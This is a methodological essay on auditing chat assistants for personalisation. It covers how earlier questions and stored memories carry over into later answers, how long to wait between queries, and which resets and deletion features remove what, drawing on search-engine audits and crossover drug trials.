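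Because a chat system's earlier answers can affect its later ones, a chance difference between two accounts can grow. Suppose an auditor asks two identical accounts which city in Portugal would be best to move to, and random sampling leads one to get Lisbon and the other Porto. The auditor then asks both how much rent to expect. The accounts have sent the same messages, but one answer gives rents in Lisbon and the other in Porto. On a search engine, noise in one list of results would usually not affect later lists.

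The effect of question A on question B includes the effect of the assistant's answer to A, which complicates the carry-over formula. An auditor who asks A and then B once measures the effect of only one possible answer. To find the average effect, the auditor has to repeat the sequence from the beginning, with a new answer to A each time.

An auditor can separate the two effects by using the API. A developer sends the model the entire conversation with each request, including the model's earlier replies, and can write those replies by hand. An auditor can therefore keep the answer to A fixed and change only the question, or do the reverse. This isn't possible in the consumer app, where the assistant writes its own replies.

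### Stored text need not expire

Search engines kept long records too, but the effect of one search on the next soon wore off. A note saved by a chat system, such as "User likes Nirvana", has no such limit, because the system can read it as easily after a year as on the first day.

Since June 2026, ChatGPT has updated some of its notes about users as time passes. In OpenAI's example, reported by Android Authority, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes one that the user went there in July 2026, so the trip stays on record. Notes about a user's tastes or worries have no date to trigger an update, though later chats may lead ChatGPT to change them.

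Notes can also outlast the conversations they came from. ChatGPT does not automatically delete a saved memory when the user deletes the chat it came from. Claude's older memory dropped information from deleted chats, but its current one keeps the notes until the user deletes them separately. Gemini deletes chats after three, 18 or 36 months, depending on the user's setting, unless the user turns automatic deletion off, and even three months is longer than many audits last.

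Earlier messages can affect ChatGPT's answers again after an auditor turns memory off and back on. Past chats stay in the account unless the auditor deletes them, so once memory is on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them, including from chats that contain old test questions.

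## When earlier queries are contamination and when they are the finding

Old messages can affect new answers in many ways, and some audits are designed to measure those effects. For example, an auditor might seed an account with a month of questions about pregnancy to see how they change later answers. Removing every trace of those questions before each test question, as an auditor might do to prevent carry-over, would remove the effect being tested.

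Medical researchers also have to choose whether to remove carry-over or measure it. In a crossover trial, each patient takes one treatment and then another, and the first may still be working when the second begins. According to *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, researchers usually add a washout period between the two because the leftover effect interferes with comparing the treatments. Other researchers run sequential trials, known as SMARTs, which randomly assign patients to treatments at several stages. *A case study of SMART attributes* lists the chance to study delayed effects and interactions between treatments among the advantages of this design.

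Carry-over is therefore not noise in itself. Whether an auditor should remove it depends on the question the audit asks.

### What an answer depends on

Because a chat system picks its words partly at random, an auditor can describe its behaviour as a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible answer:

**P(answer | q, a, m, c, t)**

Here q is the test question, a is the account's attributes (such as name or age), m is its stored memory, c is the conversation context and t is the time, which matters because the provider may update the system.

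To compare two distributions, the auditor can score each answer, for instance 1 if it tells the user to see a doctor and 0 if not, and average the scores over many runs. Let Y(q, a, m, c, t) be that average. Unlike D in the carry-over formula, the difference between two averages can be negative, so random variation tends to cancel out over many runs. The score also shows the direction of a difference, but it misses any difference the auditor did not think to score.

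### Four effects an auditor might measure

The table defines four effects. A zero means the memory or conversation is empty, and M(h) is what the system has stored from a history h.

| What the auditor wants to know | Comparison | History to keep | History to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute effect: does a name, age or other attribute change the answer by itself? | Y(q, a₁, 0, 0, t) − Y(q, a₀, 0, 0, t) | None | All stored memory and earlier turns |
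| Memory effect: what does one stored note, n, change? | Y(q, a, m + n, 0, t) − Y(q, a, m, 0, t) | The note in one account, and the same other memories in both | Earlier turns and anything stored from test questions |
| History effect: what does a realistic past change in total? | Y(q, a, M(h), 0, t) − Y(q, a, 0, 0, t) | The whole seeded history and everything the system stored from it | Anything stored from test questions |
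| Conversation effect: how do earlier turns change the answer? | Y(q, a, m, c, t) − Y(q, a, m, 0, t) | The turns under test, including the assistant's replies | Other test questions and their answers |

The attribute effect is the closest to what the résumé experiments measure. On ChatGPT, the auditor should measure it with memory empty but still switched on, so that the account name can reach the model.

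To measure a memory effect, the auditor compares an answer given with the note to one given without it. *ConMem* (2026) describes an automated judge that reads such a pair, along with the note and the user's history. The judge decides whether the system used the note and whether this materially changed the answer, then labels the effect useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. Unsupported or overgeneralised uses of a memory count as risky. An auditor would need many such pairs to estimate a note's average effect.

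The history effect also depends on whether the system saves the note. Suppose the note "User is pregnant" raises the share of restaurant recommendations that mention alcohol-free drinks from 10% to 60%, a memory effect of 50 percentage points. If the system saves such a note for one pregnant user in five, and nothing else in their histories matters, the history effect is only 10 points. An auditor who writes the note into memory by hand learns how the system uses it, but not how often real users would have it.

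When the earlier turns are a single question and its answer, the conversation effect is the carry-over from that question to the test question. The auditor should measure it with two conversations run at the same time, because asking the test question twice, at the start and end of one conversation, would leave the first answer in the context, where it could influence the second.

### Keep the seeded history, remove the traces of test questions

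All four comparisons follow one rule: keep the seeded history and remove what the test questions themselves leave behind.

When an auditor asks the tenth test question, the account's history consists of the seeded history, s, and everything left by the first nine test questions, r, including the assistant's answers and any notes it saved. The auditor wants the tenth answer to depend on s but not on r. Before each test question, the auditor should therefore restore the account to its seeded state, not to an empty one. These two states are the same only for the attribute effect, where there is no seeded history.

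Whether a message belongs to s or r depends on why the auditor sent it. "What can I eat while pregnant?" is part of the seeded history if the auditor sent it to establish that the user is pregnant. If the auditor sent it to compare dietary advice across accounts, it is a test question, and its effect on the next one is contamination. The auditor should assign each message to s or r before collecting any answers. Otherwise the auditor would be tempted to relabel contamination as a finding if it produced an interesting difference.

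### The nurse who asks about doses

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she is a nurse, and later in the conversation asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller. An auditor who removes all earlier messages would remove this information, although the provider may want it to affect the answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the company wants its models to behave, discusses a very similar case. Anthropic writes that a user's message may make a borderline request more credible and change "whether or how Claude ought to respond", as when a doctor asks about maximum doses. The company adds that such claims may be false.

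A user's role can make a large difference to how models answer. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same 19 mental health cases, written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to caregivers and patients. For questions about medication, the figures were 58% and over 95%. The role may not explain the whole gap, because the wording differed too. The clinician versions used medical chart shorthand and named the diagnosis, while the patient versions had spelling mistakes.

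In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with questions about recovering from opioid addiction. They rewrote 5,107 questions from the viewpoint of a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner (a group that included nurses) and put them to five models. The models gave patients and caregivers answers with 19% less knowledge and 17% more support than they gave practitioners. They refused 15% of the patients' questions and 5% of the practitioners'. Almost none of the questions stated the role outright, as in "I am a patient", so a test question can reveal a role through its wording alone. In a chat, that role stays in the context for the next question.

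Flathers and colleagues sent each case as a single message, so the role was part of the test question. To learn whether a role mentioned earlier has the same effect, an auditor would measure the conversation effect of "I'm a nurse on a hospital ward". The comparison conversation could begin with "I'm an accountant at a hospital", so that both conversations include an earlier message about work.

An auditor with ten questions about doses should ask each one in its own copy of the conversation, directly after the message about the user's job. If the auditor asked them one after another, the tenth would look like part of a series about the limits of ten drugs. The assistant might then become more cautious, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that it gives nurses little information.

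The rule is harder to apply when the auditor wants to study persistence. For example, the nurse might ask for a dose above the recommended limit, get a refusal and keep insisting. The insistent messages belong to the seeded history because the auditor wants to measure their effect. But if the auditor asks the test question after the second, fourth and sixth insistent messages in one conversation, that conversation will contain the model's earlier answers to the question, and the model may repeat them. It is better to hold three separate conversations, with two, four and six insistent messages, and ask the test question once at the end of each.

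Some questions make sense only after an earlier one, such as "And for a child?" after a question about an adult dose. The auditor can treat the two as a single test and remove both before starting the next one.

If real nurses often ask about doses, a history without such questions would be unrealistic. The auditor can then add some to the seeded history, but they should be the same ones before every test question. Earlier test questions are a poor substitute because their number grows as the audit goes on.

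### Thirty days of search history

Hannák and colleagues looked for a lasting effect of history on Google and Bing. For each kind of history, they created 22 accounts per search engine. Twenty acted like members of different demographic groups, such as people over 65 or people with no college education, and the other two were controls with no seeded history. They used data from Quantcast, a web analytics firm, to find websites that were especially popular with each group. Every day, each seeded account searched for 100 of these sites by name, then ran the same 120 test questions as the controls.

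After 30 days, the seeded accounts were still getting almost the same results as the controls, even when they also clicked on the sites they had searched for. In a further test, on Google only, accounts spent the month visiting websites that carried Google's tracking cookies, and this had no measurable effect either.

These histories might have been too varied for a search engine to detect a pattern, so the researchers tried a simpler one. Ten accounts on each search engine ran six news searches four times a day. Each account had its own news site, such as Fox News, and clicked on it whenever it appeared in the top ten results. A month of this did not move the site up. On average, it ranked almost exactly where it did for an account that never clicked. The same searches built the history and tested its effect, so removing the earlier ones would have removed what the researchers wanted to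 study.

The results surprised Hannák and colleagues, who suggested that a user's history might affect search results only briefly, through carry-over. If so, the 11-minute wait they used to avoid contamination also removed the only history-based personalisation there was.

The experiments could not settle this. Asking 120 test questions 11 minutes apart takes 22 hours, so most came many hours after the last seeded search. By then, any brief effect of the seeded searches would have worn off, along with the effects of earlier test questions. Waiting between questions therefore removes both kinds of carry-over, though an auditor may want to keep the effect of the seeded searches.

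The test questions may also have hidden a lasting effect. They made up 120 of the 220 searches (55%) that each seeded account ran per day, and every account ran the same ones. If Google built profiles from all these searches, the shared questions would have made the profiles more alike. The news experiment largely avoids this problem because its accounts ran no unrelated test questions, and it still found no lasting effect.

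Danny Sullivan's search for "Windows 8" is evidence on the other side, because Google did respond to his past visits to a site. His account had years of real use behind it, while the researchers' accounts were a month old at most. The suggestion would also mean that history had no effect at all on Bing, where the team found no carry-over, even though Microsoft had introduced a feature in 2011 that used people's previous searches. Hannák and colleagues acknowledged that their method could detect personalisation but could not prove its absence.

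### Does a clean account tell us about real users?

Few people use an assistant with an empty memory, so an auditor who tests only clean accounts may learn little about the answers most people get. Wang and colleagues found support for this objection when they compared ChatGPT and Gemini users with models that had no user attached.

Auditors have good reason to seed accounts with realistic histories, but not to leave the test questions in them. No real user asks an auditor's 120 questions every day, so removing them makes a seeded account more realistic. An empty account is still useful as a baseline, because without one the auditor cannot tell how much the history changed the answers. It also shows what new users get. Even simple seeding can help. When Wang and colleagues gave models short descriptions of invented users, the recommendations varied more than those in real users' accounts,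 though they were not necessarily the same recommendations.

The objection is more serious for the attribute effect, because an attribute may matter only in combination with certain earlier queries. An assistant might ignore a woman's name on an empty account but respond to it once she has asked about childcare. Hannák and colleagues could have missed such a combination. They varied the declared age on some accounts and gave others the searches of a particular age group, but the accounts with searches used the standard profile of a 27-year-old woman, so no account combined a declared age of 65 with the searches of a 65-year-old.

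Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tested such combinations on the social network X. They ran 1,120 sock puppet accounts for 24 days in November 2024. For each account, the language model GPT-4o was given one of 14 personas, with a background and political views, and chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona was used for 80 accounts. Twenty had a profile that matched the persona, and three other groups of 20 each had a different location, age or gender. For each persona, the platform therefore saw different attributes while the behavioural instructions stayed the same.

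The researchers measured how much more of six kinds of content, such as toxic or political posts, appeared in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. Averaged over all personas, the attributes had little effect. Two of the 18 results were statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within individual personas, 26 of 252 results were significant at that level, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change in an attribute could increase one kind of content for one persona and reduce it for another, so the effects partly cancelled out in the average. The researchers regard these individual results as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts, but their joint tests found evidence of an effect for all six kinds of content.

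This supports the worry about measuring an attribute's effect on only one kind of account. An auditor who finds no attribute effect on empty accounts should repeat the test with several seeded histories and report the result for each history as well as the average.

Hannák and colleagues' gender experiment separated users' attributes from their behaviour by running identical searches from accounts with different declared genders, so Morosini and colleagues' claim that existing audits fail to do this is too sweeping. Unlike those accounts, the ones in the newer design react to what they see. If X shows different posts to a supposed 25-year-old and a supposed 55-year-old, GPT-4o has different posts to like, and those likes can change what X shows next. The researchers kept the same rule for behaviour across accounts but let the accounts' histories diverge.

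Their result therefore includes X's first response to the attribute and everything that followed from it, not just the attribute's effect with an empty history. The influence of earlier posts on later ones is part of the finding. An AI-run account could test a chat assistant in the same way, with each reply shaping its next message. The auditor would let those conversations develop, then put each test question to a separate copy of the conversation, so that the answer could not affect the rest of the history.

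All of the accounts on X were new, so the platform may have relied more on their stated ages and names than it would for people with years of likes and follows.

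## Waiting between queries

Auditors of search engines have often waited between test queries so that the effects of earlier ones could wear off. Such a wait is a washout interval, an idea from drug trials, where it gives one treatment time to leave the body before the next begins.

In a crossover trial without a washout period between treatments, a drug may still be working when the patient starts taking a placebo. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that the placebo will then appear to help.

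In a drug trial, researchers can set the length of the wait between treatments from the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. After five half-lives, about 3% is left. For trials that compare two versions of a drug, Lebanon's Ministry of Public Health's *Guide for the Bioequivalence* normally sets a minimum of five half-lives, and states that removing 99% takes seven. Warfarin, a blood thinner, has a half-life of 25 to 60 hours, so five half-lives last at most twelve and a half days. *Design and rationale for the WARFA trial* describes a comparison of branded and generic warfarin in patients who could not ethically stop taking it. The researchers switched them from one version to the other without a break and planned to measure the results only after three weeks.

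Some drugs keep working after they have left the blood. For these drugs, the half-life of the effect is a better guide to how long to wait than the half-life of the drug, according to *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology*. If a treatment changes the patient permanently, no wait is long enough. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossover trials only for treatments whose effect disappears fairly soon after patients stop taking them. To test other treatments, researchers need a separate group of patients for each.

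Medical researchers do not always follow this advice. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 18 drug trials with washout periods of one day to 12 weeks. In 16 of them, the researchers gave no reason for the length.

### How the 11-minute wait spread

Hannák and colleagues based their 11-minute wait between queries on the timing experiment on Google. They wrote only that this wait avoids "the majority of instances" of carry-over. They used the same wait on Bing and DuckDuckGo, where they had found no carry-over, to keep their method consistent.

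Hoang and colleagues, who trained Google accounts on football and other subjects for their 2015 study, later waited 11 minutes between searches, citing the earlier result without repeating the timing experiment. Akbar, Caton and Bierig (2023) also cited it in *Personalised Filter Bias with Google and DuckDuckGo*, but waited 15 minutes on both search engines.

In *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, Hussein and Eldardiry (2020) tested whether Amazon showed more vaccine misinformation to people who had already looked at such products. Thirteen accounts each ran 29 searches a day for 14 days. Hussein and Eldardiry used the 11-minute figure for Google as a "benchmark" and waited 20 minutes between searches, but did not test the timing on Amazon. The extra nine minutes may not be enough, because a search could affect later results for longer on Amazon than on Google.

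The Amazon audit's own data suggest that some influences last much longer than 20 minutes. At nine each morning, 12 of the 13 accounts opened product pages, and some of these also added the products to a wish list or cart. All 13 then searched for nearly ten hours, starting at eleven. The home pages they saved at the end still reflected the products. On a scale from −1 to 1, the recommendations had an average misinformation score of 0.16 to 0.19 for the accounts that had opened product pages, and 0 for the account that had only searched. Because searching alone had no effect on the home page, this is not evidence that one search affects the next for ten hours. But 20 minutes is clearly not long enough for the effects of everything a user does on Amazon to wear off.

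By 2024, Hernandes and Corsi had rechecked the Google figure. Ten minutes was long enough to prevent carry-over in their pizza searches on the main results page, but they judged that wait impractical for the number of searches in their audit of news in Brazil, the UK and the US. The audit's data came from Google's news tab, where they repeated the test, saw no carry-over and concluded that any effect was negligible. They had tried two queries on one computer in Cambridge, which is weak evidence for a dataset of 143,976 results.

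Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, did not wait between queries, but for a different reason. Their browser extension ran political queries on volunteers' computers in a normal window and an incognito window at the same time. According to Google's documentation, carry-over should occur in both windows, so the researchers expected it not to affect the difference between them.

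### What waiting costs

Hannák and colleagues ran 120 queries a day with an 11-minute wait between them, which took 22 hours. That left time for only ten more queries a day, or for a 12-minute wait. With the same 11-minute wait, the 105 queries that Robertson and colleagues ran on each volunteer's computer would have taken more than 19 hours.

Hernandes and Corsi ran each of 2,298 search terms five times. With an 11-minute wait between queries, one browser would have needed 88 days, but they collected their data in 21 days. Using several browsers in parallel would have been faster, but searches in one might have affected results in another. In the Cambridge test, the search for train tickets in a normal window also changed the pizza results in an incognito window.

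Longer waits soon become impractical with a single account. Asking 120 questions would take four months with a day between them, and more than two years with a week between them.

### What the argument for waiting assumes

The argument for a washout interval has three premises:

1. The influence of an earlier query fades with time.
2. Someone has recently measured how long this takes on the system under test.
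3. Nothing else that affects the answer changes during the wait.

### Does the influence fade?

On Google, the effect of one search on the next was strong when the wait between them was less than ten minutes and absent when it was longer. This looks more like a time limit in Google's software than a gradual decline, like that of a drug wearing off.

Waiting slightly too short a time matters more when the carry-over effect ends at a time limit than when it fades gradually. Waiting four half-lives instead of five for a drug to clear leaves 6% in the body instead of 3%. But if Google raised a ten-minute limit to 12 minutes, an auditor who waited 11 minutes would still get the whole effect.

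In chat, the influence of an earlier question may not fade with time, whether it comes through conversation context or stored memory. A stored note can keep affecting answers after the conversation that produced it has ended.

Waiting can even make carry-over worse if the system writes its memories after a delay. Anthropic documents such a delay for Claude's older memory, which uses a daily summary of past conversations, but Claude's current memory has none. If an auditor asks an account with the older memory about the signs of burnout at 10:00, then asks about a raise in a new conversation at 10:11, the burnout question has probably not reached the summary. By the next morning it may well have, so an auditor who waited a day could get a more contaminated answer than one who waited 11 minutes.

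OpenAI warns on its help page that "it can take time" for deletions and memory updates to take effect, but gives no timetable. Google documents a delay of days, but only for changes in connected apps. An auditor of ChatGPT or Gemini therefore cannot look up how long a test question takes to reach stored memory.

### Has anyone measured how long it takes?

*Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* states that researchers who assume no carry-over remains should have theoretical or empirical support for that assumption. A drug's half-life provides good support because it depends on the drug and the body, which a company can't quickly change. A time limit set by Google provides weaker support because Google can change it at any time. Hannák and colleagues warned that their results from 2012 and 2013 might not hold later because search engines constantly adjust their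 personalisation.

The test by Hernandes and Corsi is some evidence that a ten-minute wait was still enough in 2024. They checked again only after ten minutes, so the effect could have ended sooner. They also tested only a couple of queries, which is too few to show that it always ends within ten minutes.

A washout interval measured for chat goes out of date even faster. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's new memory system in stages, so an interval measured on an American Plus account in June 2026 might have been wrong for a free account on the same day. An auditor has to measure the interval shortly before the audit, on accounts with the same plan, country and memory settings as those in the audit.

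### Does anything else change during the wait?

Search results change by themselves, especially for news. Akbar and colleagues ran 20 queries on four consecutive days in the summer of 2020, including "corona virus" and "stimulus check", and compared each later day with the first. 32–35% of Google's results had changed with cookies enabled, and 28–41% with cookies disabled. The researchers took the change with cookies enabled as a sign that search history affects results, but since results changed about as much without cookies, much of the change probably came from the news and from Google's index rather than from earlier searches.

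Hannák and colleagues ran the accounts in lock-step, with every account sending the same query at the same moment. If the index changed during the 11-minute wait between queries, it changed for all the accounts.

Lock-step also helps in chat, where a provider may update the model during a long wait. But it cannot keep an account's stored memory from changing during that wait, because OpenAI designed ChatGPT's newer memory to update its notes as time passes. If an auditor seeds an account with the message "I'm 12 weeks pregnant" and then asks one test question a day for 120 days, the imaginary user will be 29 weeks pregnant by the end. The first and last questions would in effect go to different users, and every seeded account would change in the same way.

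### Measuring the decay on a chat system

An auditor can find out whether waiting works by running an experiment with separate accounts for each wait:

1. Choose two questions, the first of which should leave a recognisable trace in the answer to the second. For example, ask "What are the signs of burnout?" and then "Should I ask for a raise?", and score the second answer 1 if it mentions exhaustion and 0 if it does not.
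2. Create pairs of new accounts with the same plan, country and memory settings. Assign each pair at random to a wait of zero, ten minutes, an hour, a day or a week.
3. In each pair, pick one account at random to ask about burnout. The other asks something unrelated, such as "What causes the tides?"
4. After the wait, open a new conversation on both accounts and ask about the raise at the same moment.
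5. For each wait, subtract the share of "tides" accounts that score 1 from the share of "burnout" accounts that do.

The last step measures the carry-over that remains after that wait. The question about tides keeps the number of messages equal, so that a usage limit, for instance, does not affect only one account in the pair. The new conversation keeps the burnout question out of the context.

Each account asks about the raise only once, because if the same account asked after ten minutes and again after an hour, the system could draw on its first answer when it wrote the second. It also helps to stagger the first questions. The accounts with a week's wait can ask theirs at noon on one Monday and the others later, so that all of them ask about the raise at noon on the next Monday. Otherwise, if the model changed during the week, one wait could look better than another only because a different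 model wrote the answers.

Carry-over might fall steadily as the wait grows, in which case the auditor can use the results to choose a wait. It might stay the same from zero to a week, in which case waiting doesn't help and the auditor needs a reset. Or it might be absent after ten minutes and appear after a day, as would be expected with Claude's older memory because of its daily summary. The auditor should therefore run all five waits, even if the shortest ones show no effect.

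The auditor should repeat the experiment with other pairs of questions, because another pair may have a stronger carry-over effect. The auditor should also try a version in which the accounts ask 20 test questions before the wait, since a real audit involves many questions and the system may be more likely to retain a subject that comes up repeatedly.

### Deciding that the effect has gone

An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test for each wait and chooses the first one with no significant difference may choose a wait that still allows a lot of carry-over. Say the auditor has 50 pairs with a wait of one day, and the answer mentions exhaustion on ten of the "burnout" accounts (20%) and six of the "tides" accounts (12%). The p-value for this difference of eight percentage points is about 0.27, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6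 to 22 points, so the data are compatible with no carry-over and also with a large amount of it.

Researchers often conclude that a wait was long enough because a test found no significant difference. *Short-term effects of urban versus forest bathing* describes a crossover trial with 36 people and a one-week washout period. To show that a week was enough, the researchers compared measurements taken before each of the two periods and reported that most did not differ significantly. A trial of that size could easily miss a leftover effect. The fewer people or accounts a study has, the more likely any given wait is to pass this test.

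An equivalence test reverses this. Before collecting any data, the auditor states a margin, which is the largest effect that is too small to matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is above the upper margin, and the other that it is below the lower margin. If the auditor can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can treat the effect as practically absent. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins.

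In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −4 to 20 points. The one-day wait fails because the interval extends beyond the margin of ten points either way. The auditor cannot yet tell whether carry-over remains, and needs more accounts.

The reverse can happen in an experiment with thousands of accounts, where a carry-over of two points might be statistically significant and still lie well inside the margin. The auditor could then call it real but too small to matter. To weigh the evidence for no effect at all, an auditor can use a Bayes factor, which *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) describes alongside equivalence tests.

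Tomek and colleagues suggest basing the margin on the effect that would matter, since no formula gives the right one. In their example, muscle fatigue might be due to a rise in acidity of about 0.3 pH units, so they set the margin at 0.1, a third of that. By the same reasoning, an auditor looking for a 30-point gap between men and women could accept ten points of carry-over. But the experiment measures the effect of one earlier question, and the last question in an audit may follow as many as 119. If several earlier questions push the answer in the same direction, their combined effect could exceed the margin even though each one's effect is below it. The version with 20 earlier questions is a better test of this combined effect.

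The margin largely determines how many accounts the auditor needs. If 5% of answers mention exhaustion anyway, the auditor needs roughly 82 pairs per wait for an 80% chance of passing a ten-point margin when there is no carry-over. That makes 820 accounts for the five waits, fewer than the 1,120 that Morosini and colleagues ran on X. With a five-point margin, the number quadruples. If 30% of answers mention exhaustion anyway, even the ten-point margin requires about 3,600 accounts. Choosing a trace that seldom appears by chance, like the pages about the Turing test among the results for "touring", therefore reduces the number of accounts needed.

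An average can also hide a strong effect on a few accounts. In the conversations Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved about one memory for every 11 user messages. If it saved a note about burnout on one account in 11, and the note changed the advice every time, the average carry-over would be nine points, just inside a ten-point margin. The auditor should check each account's memory page, but only after the assistant has answered the question about the raise. The audit should then report how many accounts have a note about burnout and what advice those accounts received. Asking the assistant beforehand what it remembers would add another message to the history.

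## Resetting a chat system between test questions

A washout interval works only if the effect of an earlier question fades with time, which may not happen in chat. A reset removes the earlier question instead. In a chat app, an auditor can open a new conversation, use a temporary chat, turn off memory, delete stored data or create a new account. Through the API, the auditor can send the model a saved conversation with one new question at the end.

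An audit's reset should return the account to its seeded state, not to an empty one, so the reset that removes the most is not necessarily the best.

### What each reset removes

The table is based on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* and the two companies' help pages on memory, as they stood in October and November 2026.

| Reset | What it removes | What may remain | What happens to the seeded history |
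|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | Conversation context | Stored memory, past chats, custom instructions | It stays if it is in memory or past chats, but not if it was in the old conversation |
| Temporary chat in ChatGPT, "Personalized" | Conversation context; the chat adds nothing to memory | Existing memories, including any from earlier test questions | It stays, as far as memory holds it |
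| Temporary chat in ChatGPT, "Unpersonalized", or incognito chat in Claude | Conversation context and the use of memory | Limited safety context in ChatGPT; personal preferences and styles in Claude | It has no effect in that chat |
| Memory switched off | The use of stored memory | The current conversation; old chats, from which ChatGPT can later form new memories | It has no effect while memory is off, unless it is in the current conversation |
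| Deleting memories and chats | The records that the user can find and delete | Anything the deletion missed, files, connected accounts | It goes, unless the auditor deletes selectively |
| New account | Everything the system stored under the old account | Location, device and other signals that the accounts share | It goes, and the auditor has to seed the account again |
| Replay through the API | Everything outside the request | Only what the auditor includes | It stays, identical each time, but only as text in the request |

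Opening a new conversation is the easiest reset and the least complete. In their survey of ChatGPT and Gemini users, Wang and colleagues told participants to ask each of the 13 questions in a new chat. This left the participants' stored memory in place, as the researchers wanted, but memory could still carry information from one test question to the next. ChatGPT users also uploaded their list of saved memories before the questions began. An auditor who collects that list again at the end can see whether the test questions added anything to it, though ChatGPT may also use past chats that added nothing to the list.

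ChatGPT's personalised temporary chat comes closest to what an auditor of stored memory needs, because it can use existing memories but doesn't create or update any. The auditor can seed the account with memories through ordinary chats, then ask each test question in its own temporary chat. The auditor has to choose the setting before the first message and must not save the chat afterwards, because saving turns it into an ordinary chat that memory can use.

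Zahn (2026) dates the option to personalise temporary chats to late August 2026 in *ChatGPT*, an article on the technology site Notebookcheck. OpenAI's release notes mentioned only paid plans, but Zahn also found the option on a free account in Germany. An audit report that says only "we used temporary chats" is ambiguous, so the auditor should give the date and say whether the chats were personalised. OpenAI also does not say explicitly whether a personalised temporary chat searches past chats as an ordinary chat does. An auditor can find out by asking a few questions in both kinds of chat.

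Claude has no chat mode that reads memory without adding to it. Incognito chats and chats with memory switched off neither read memory nor add to it. Incognito chats still use the personal preferences in the user's settings, so an auditor could write "I am pregnant" there. But the test would then measure the effect of a standing instruction, which Claude may treat differently from a note it saved to memory.

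To test how Claude's own notes affect its answers, the auditor can ask each question in an ordinary chat and then restore the notes to their original state. Claude lists its notes by topic and lets the user edit them. The auditor should copy every note before the first test question. After each question, the auditor should delete the chat, delete any new notes and restore any that have changed. Pausing memory would not work for this test, because Claude neither uses its notes nor adds to them during a pause.

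Using a new account for each test question avoids the work of resetting an existing one, but the auditor has to repeat the whole seeded history every time, and the system may save different notes each time. With 120 test questions and a month of seeding, the auditor would need 120 accounts running in parallel for each kind of user under test.

### Does deletion work?

The simplest way to try to delete something is to ask the assistant to forget it, but this failed in examples Ohrimenko (2026) gives in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. ChatGPT repeated a fact in the exchange right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Microsoft's Copilot said it would not retain a sensitive detail, and the user also removed the detail from the list of saved memories, but Copilot mentioned it again because it was still in the chat history.

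Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but deleting a test question can leave information from it in the conversation. Ohrimenko tried this with a user who had said they lived in Paris. After the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, later replies still contained enough information to work out the location.

Ohrimenko therefore counts a reply as dependent on every message the model read before writing it, and on every message those depended on. Deleting a message properly means also deleting every reply that depends on it. In an ordinary chat, where the model reads the whole conversation, that means every reply after the deleted message. Some of those replies may contain no trace of it, but nobody can be sure which. An auditor who wants to remove the third test question has to return the chat to the point just before that question.

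Information from an early message can carry over even after that message drops out of the model's context. Ohrimenko gave a small OpenAI model only the last five messages at a time. The user's location was in the first message, but it still appeared in the eighth because a reply in between had repeated it.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether the deletion buttons work. In June and July 2026, the researchers tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, choosing rare but plausible values, and worked these details into ordinary conversations. In a second version, the user pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this". The researchers then deleted the chats and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked the systems for the details.

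All five systems still revealed some of the details. The figures below are the percentages of answers that gave the correct detail when the researchers asked for it directly, first after deleting only the chats and then after deleting the memories too.

| System | Ordinary chats: memory kept | Ordinary chats: memory deleted | "Remember" phrases: memory kept | "Remember" phrases: memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
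| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

Replika still gave the detail in 13.4% and 17.8% of answers after full deletion. With Gemini, indirect questions revealed a detail 2.9% of the time, even in the version where direct questions revealed none.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Deleting memory on Copilot did almost nothing after ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after the "remember" phrases, and nothing about the deletion itself explains the difference. Gemini lacked the option to delete all memories, so the researchers could only repeat the steps they had used to delete the chats. The rate fell anyway, perhaps because of the 48-hour wait. GPT-4.1, which judged the answers, agreed with human labels 99% of the time, so its mistakes alone could account for Claude's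 0.6%.

Jarin and colleagues also had no comparison account that had never received the details, so they could not subtract lucky guesses. Some details, such as relationship status or household size, are easy to guess. Guessing is a poor explanation for others, such as ulcerative colitis and the approval of an H-1B visa, which ChatGPT still produced after deletion. So deletion probably failed at least some of the time, but the 26.7% rate may overstate how often.

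The failure may also have been temporary, since deletions can take time. When a user turns off references to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from them for deletion within 30 days. Details that remained after 48 hours might have been deleted by then, but few auditors can wait a month between two questions.

The problem predates the current memory systems. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought them back, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

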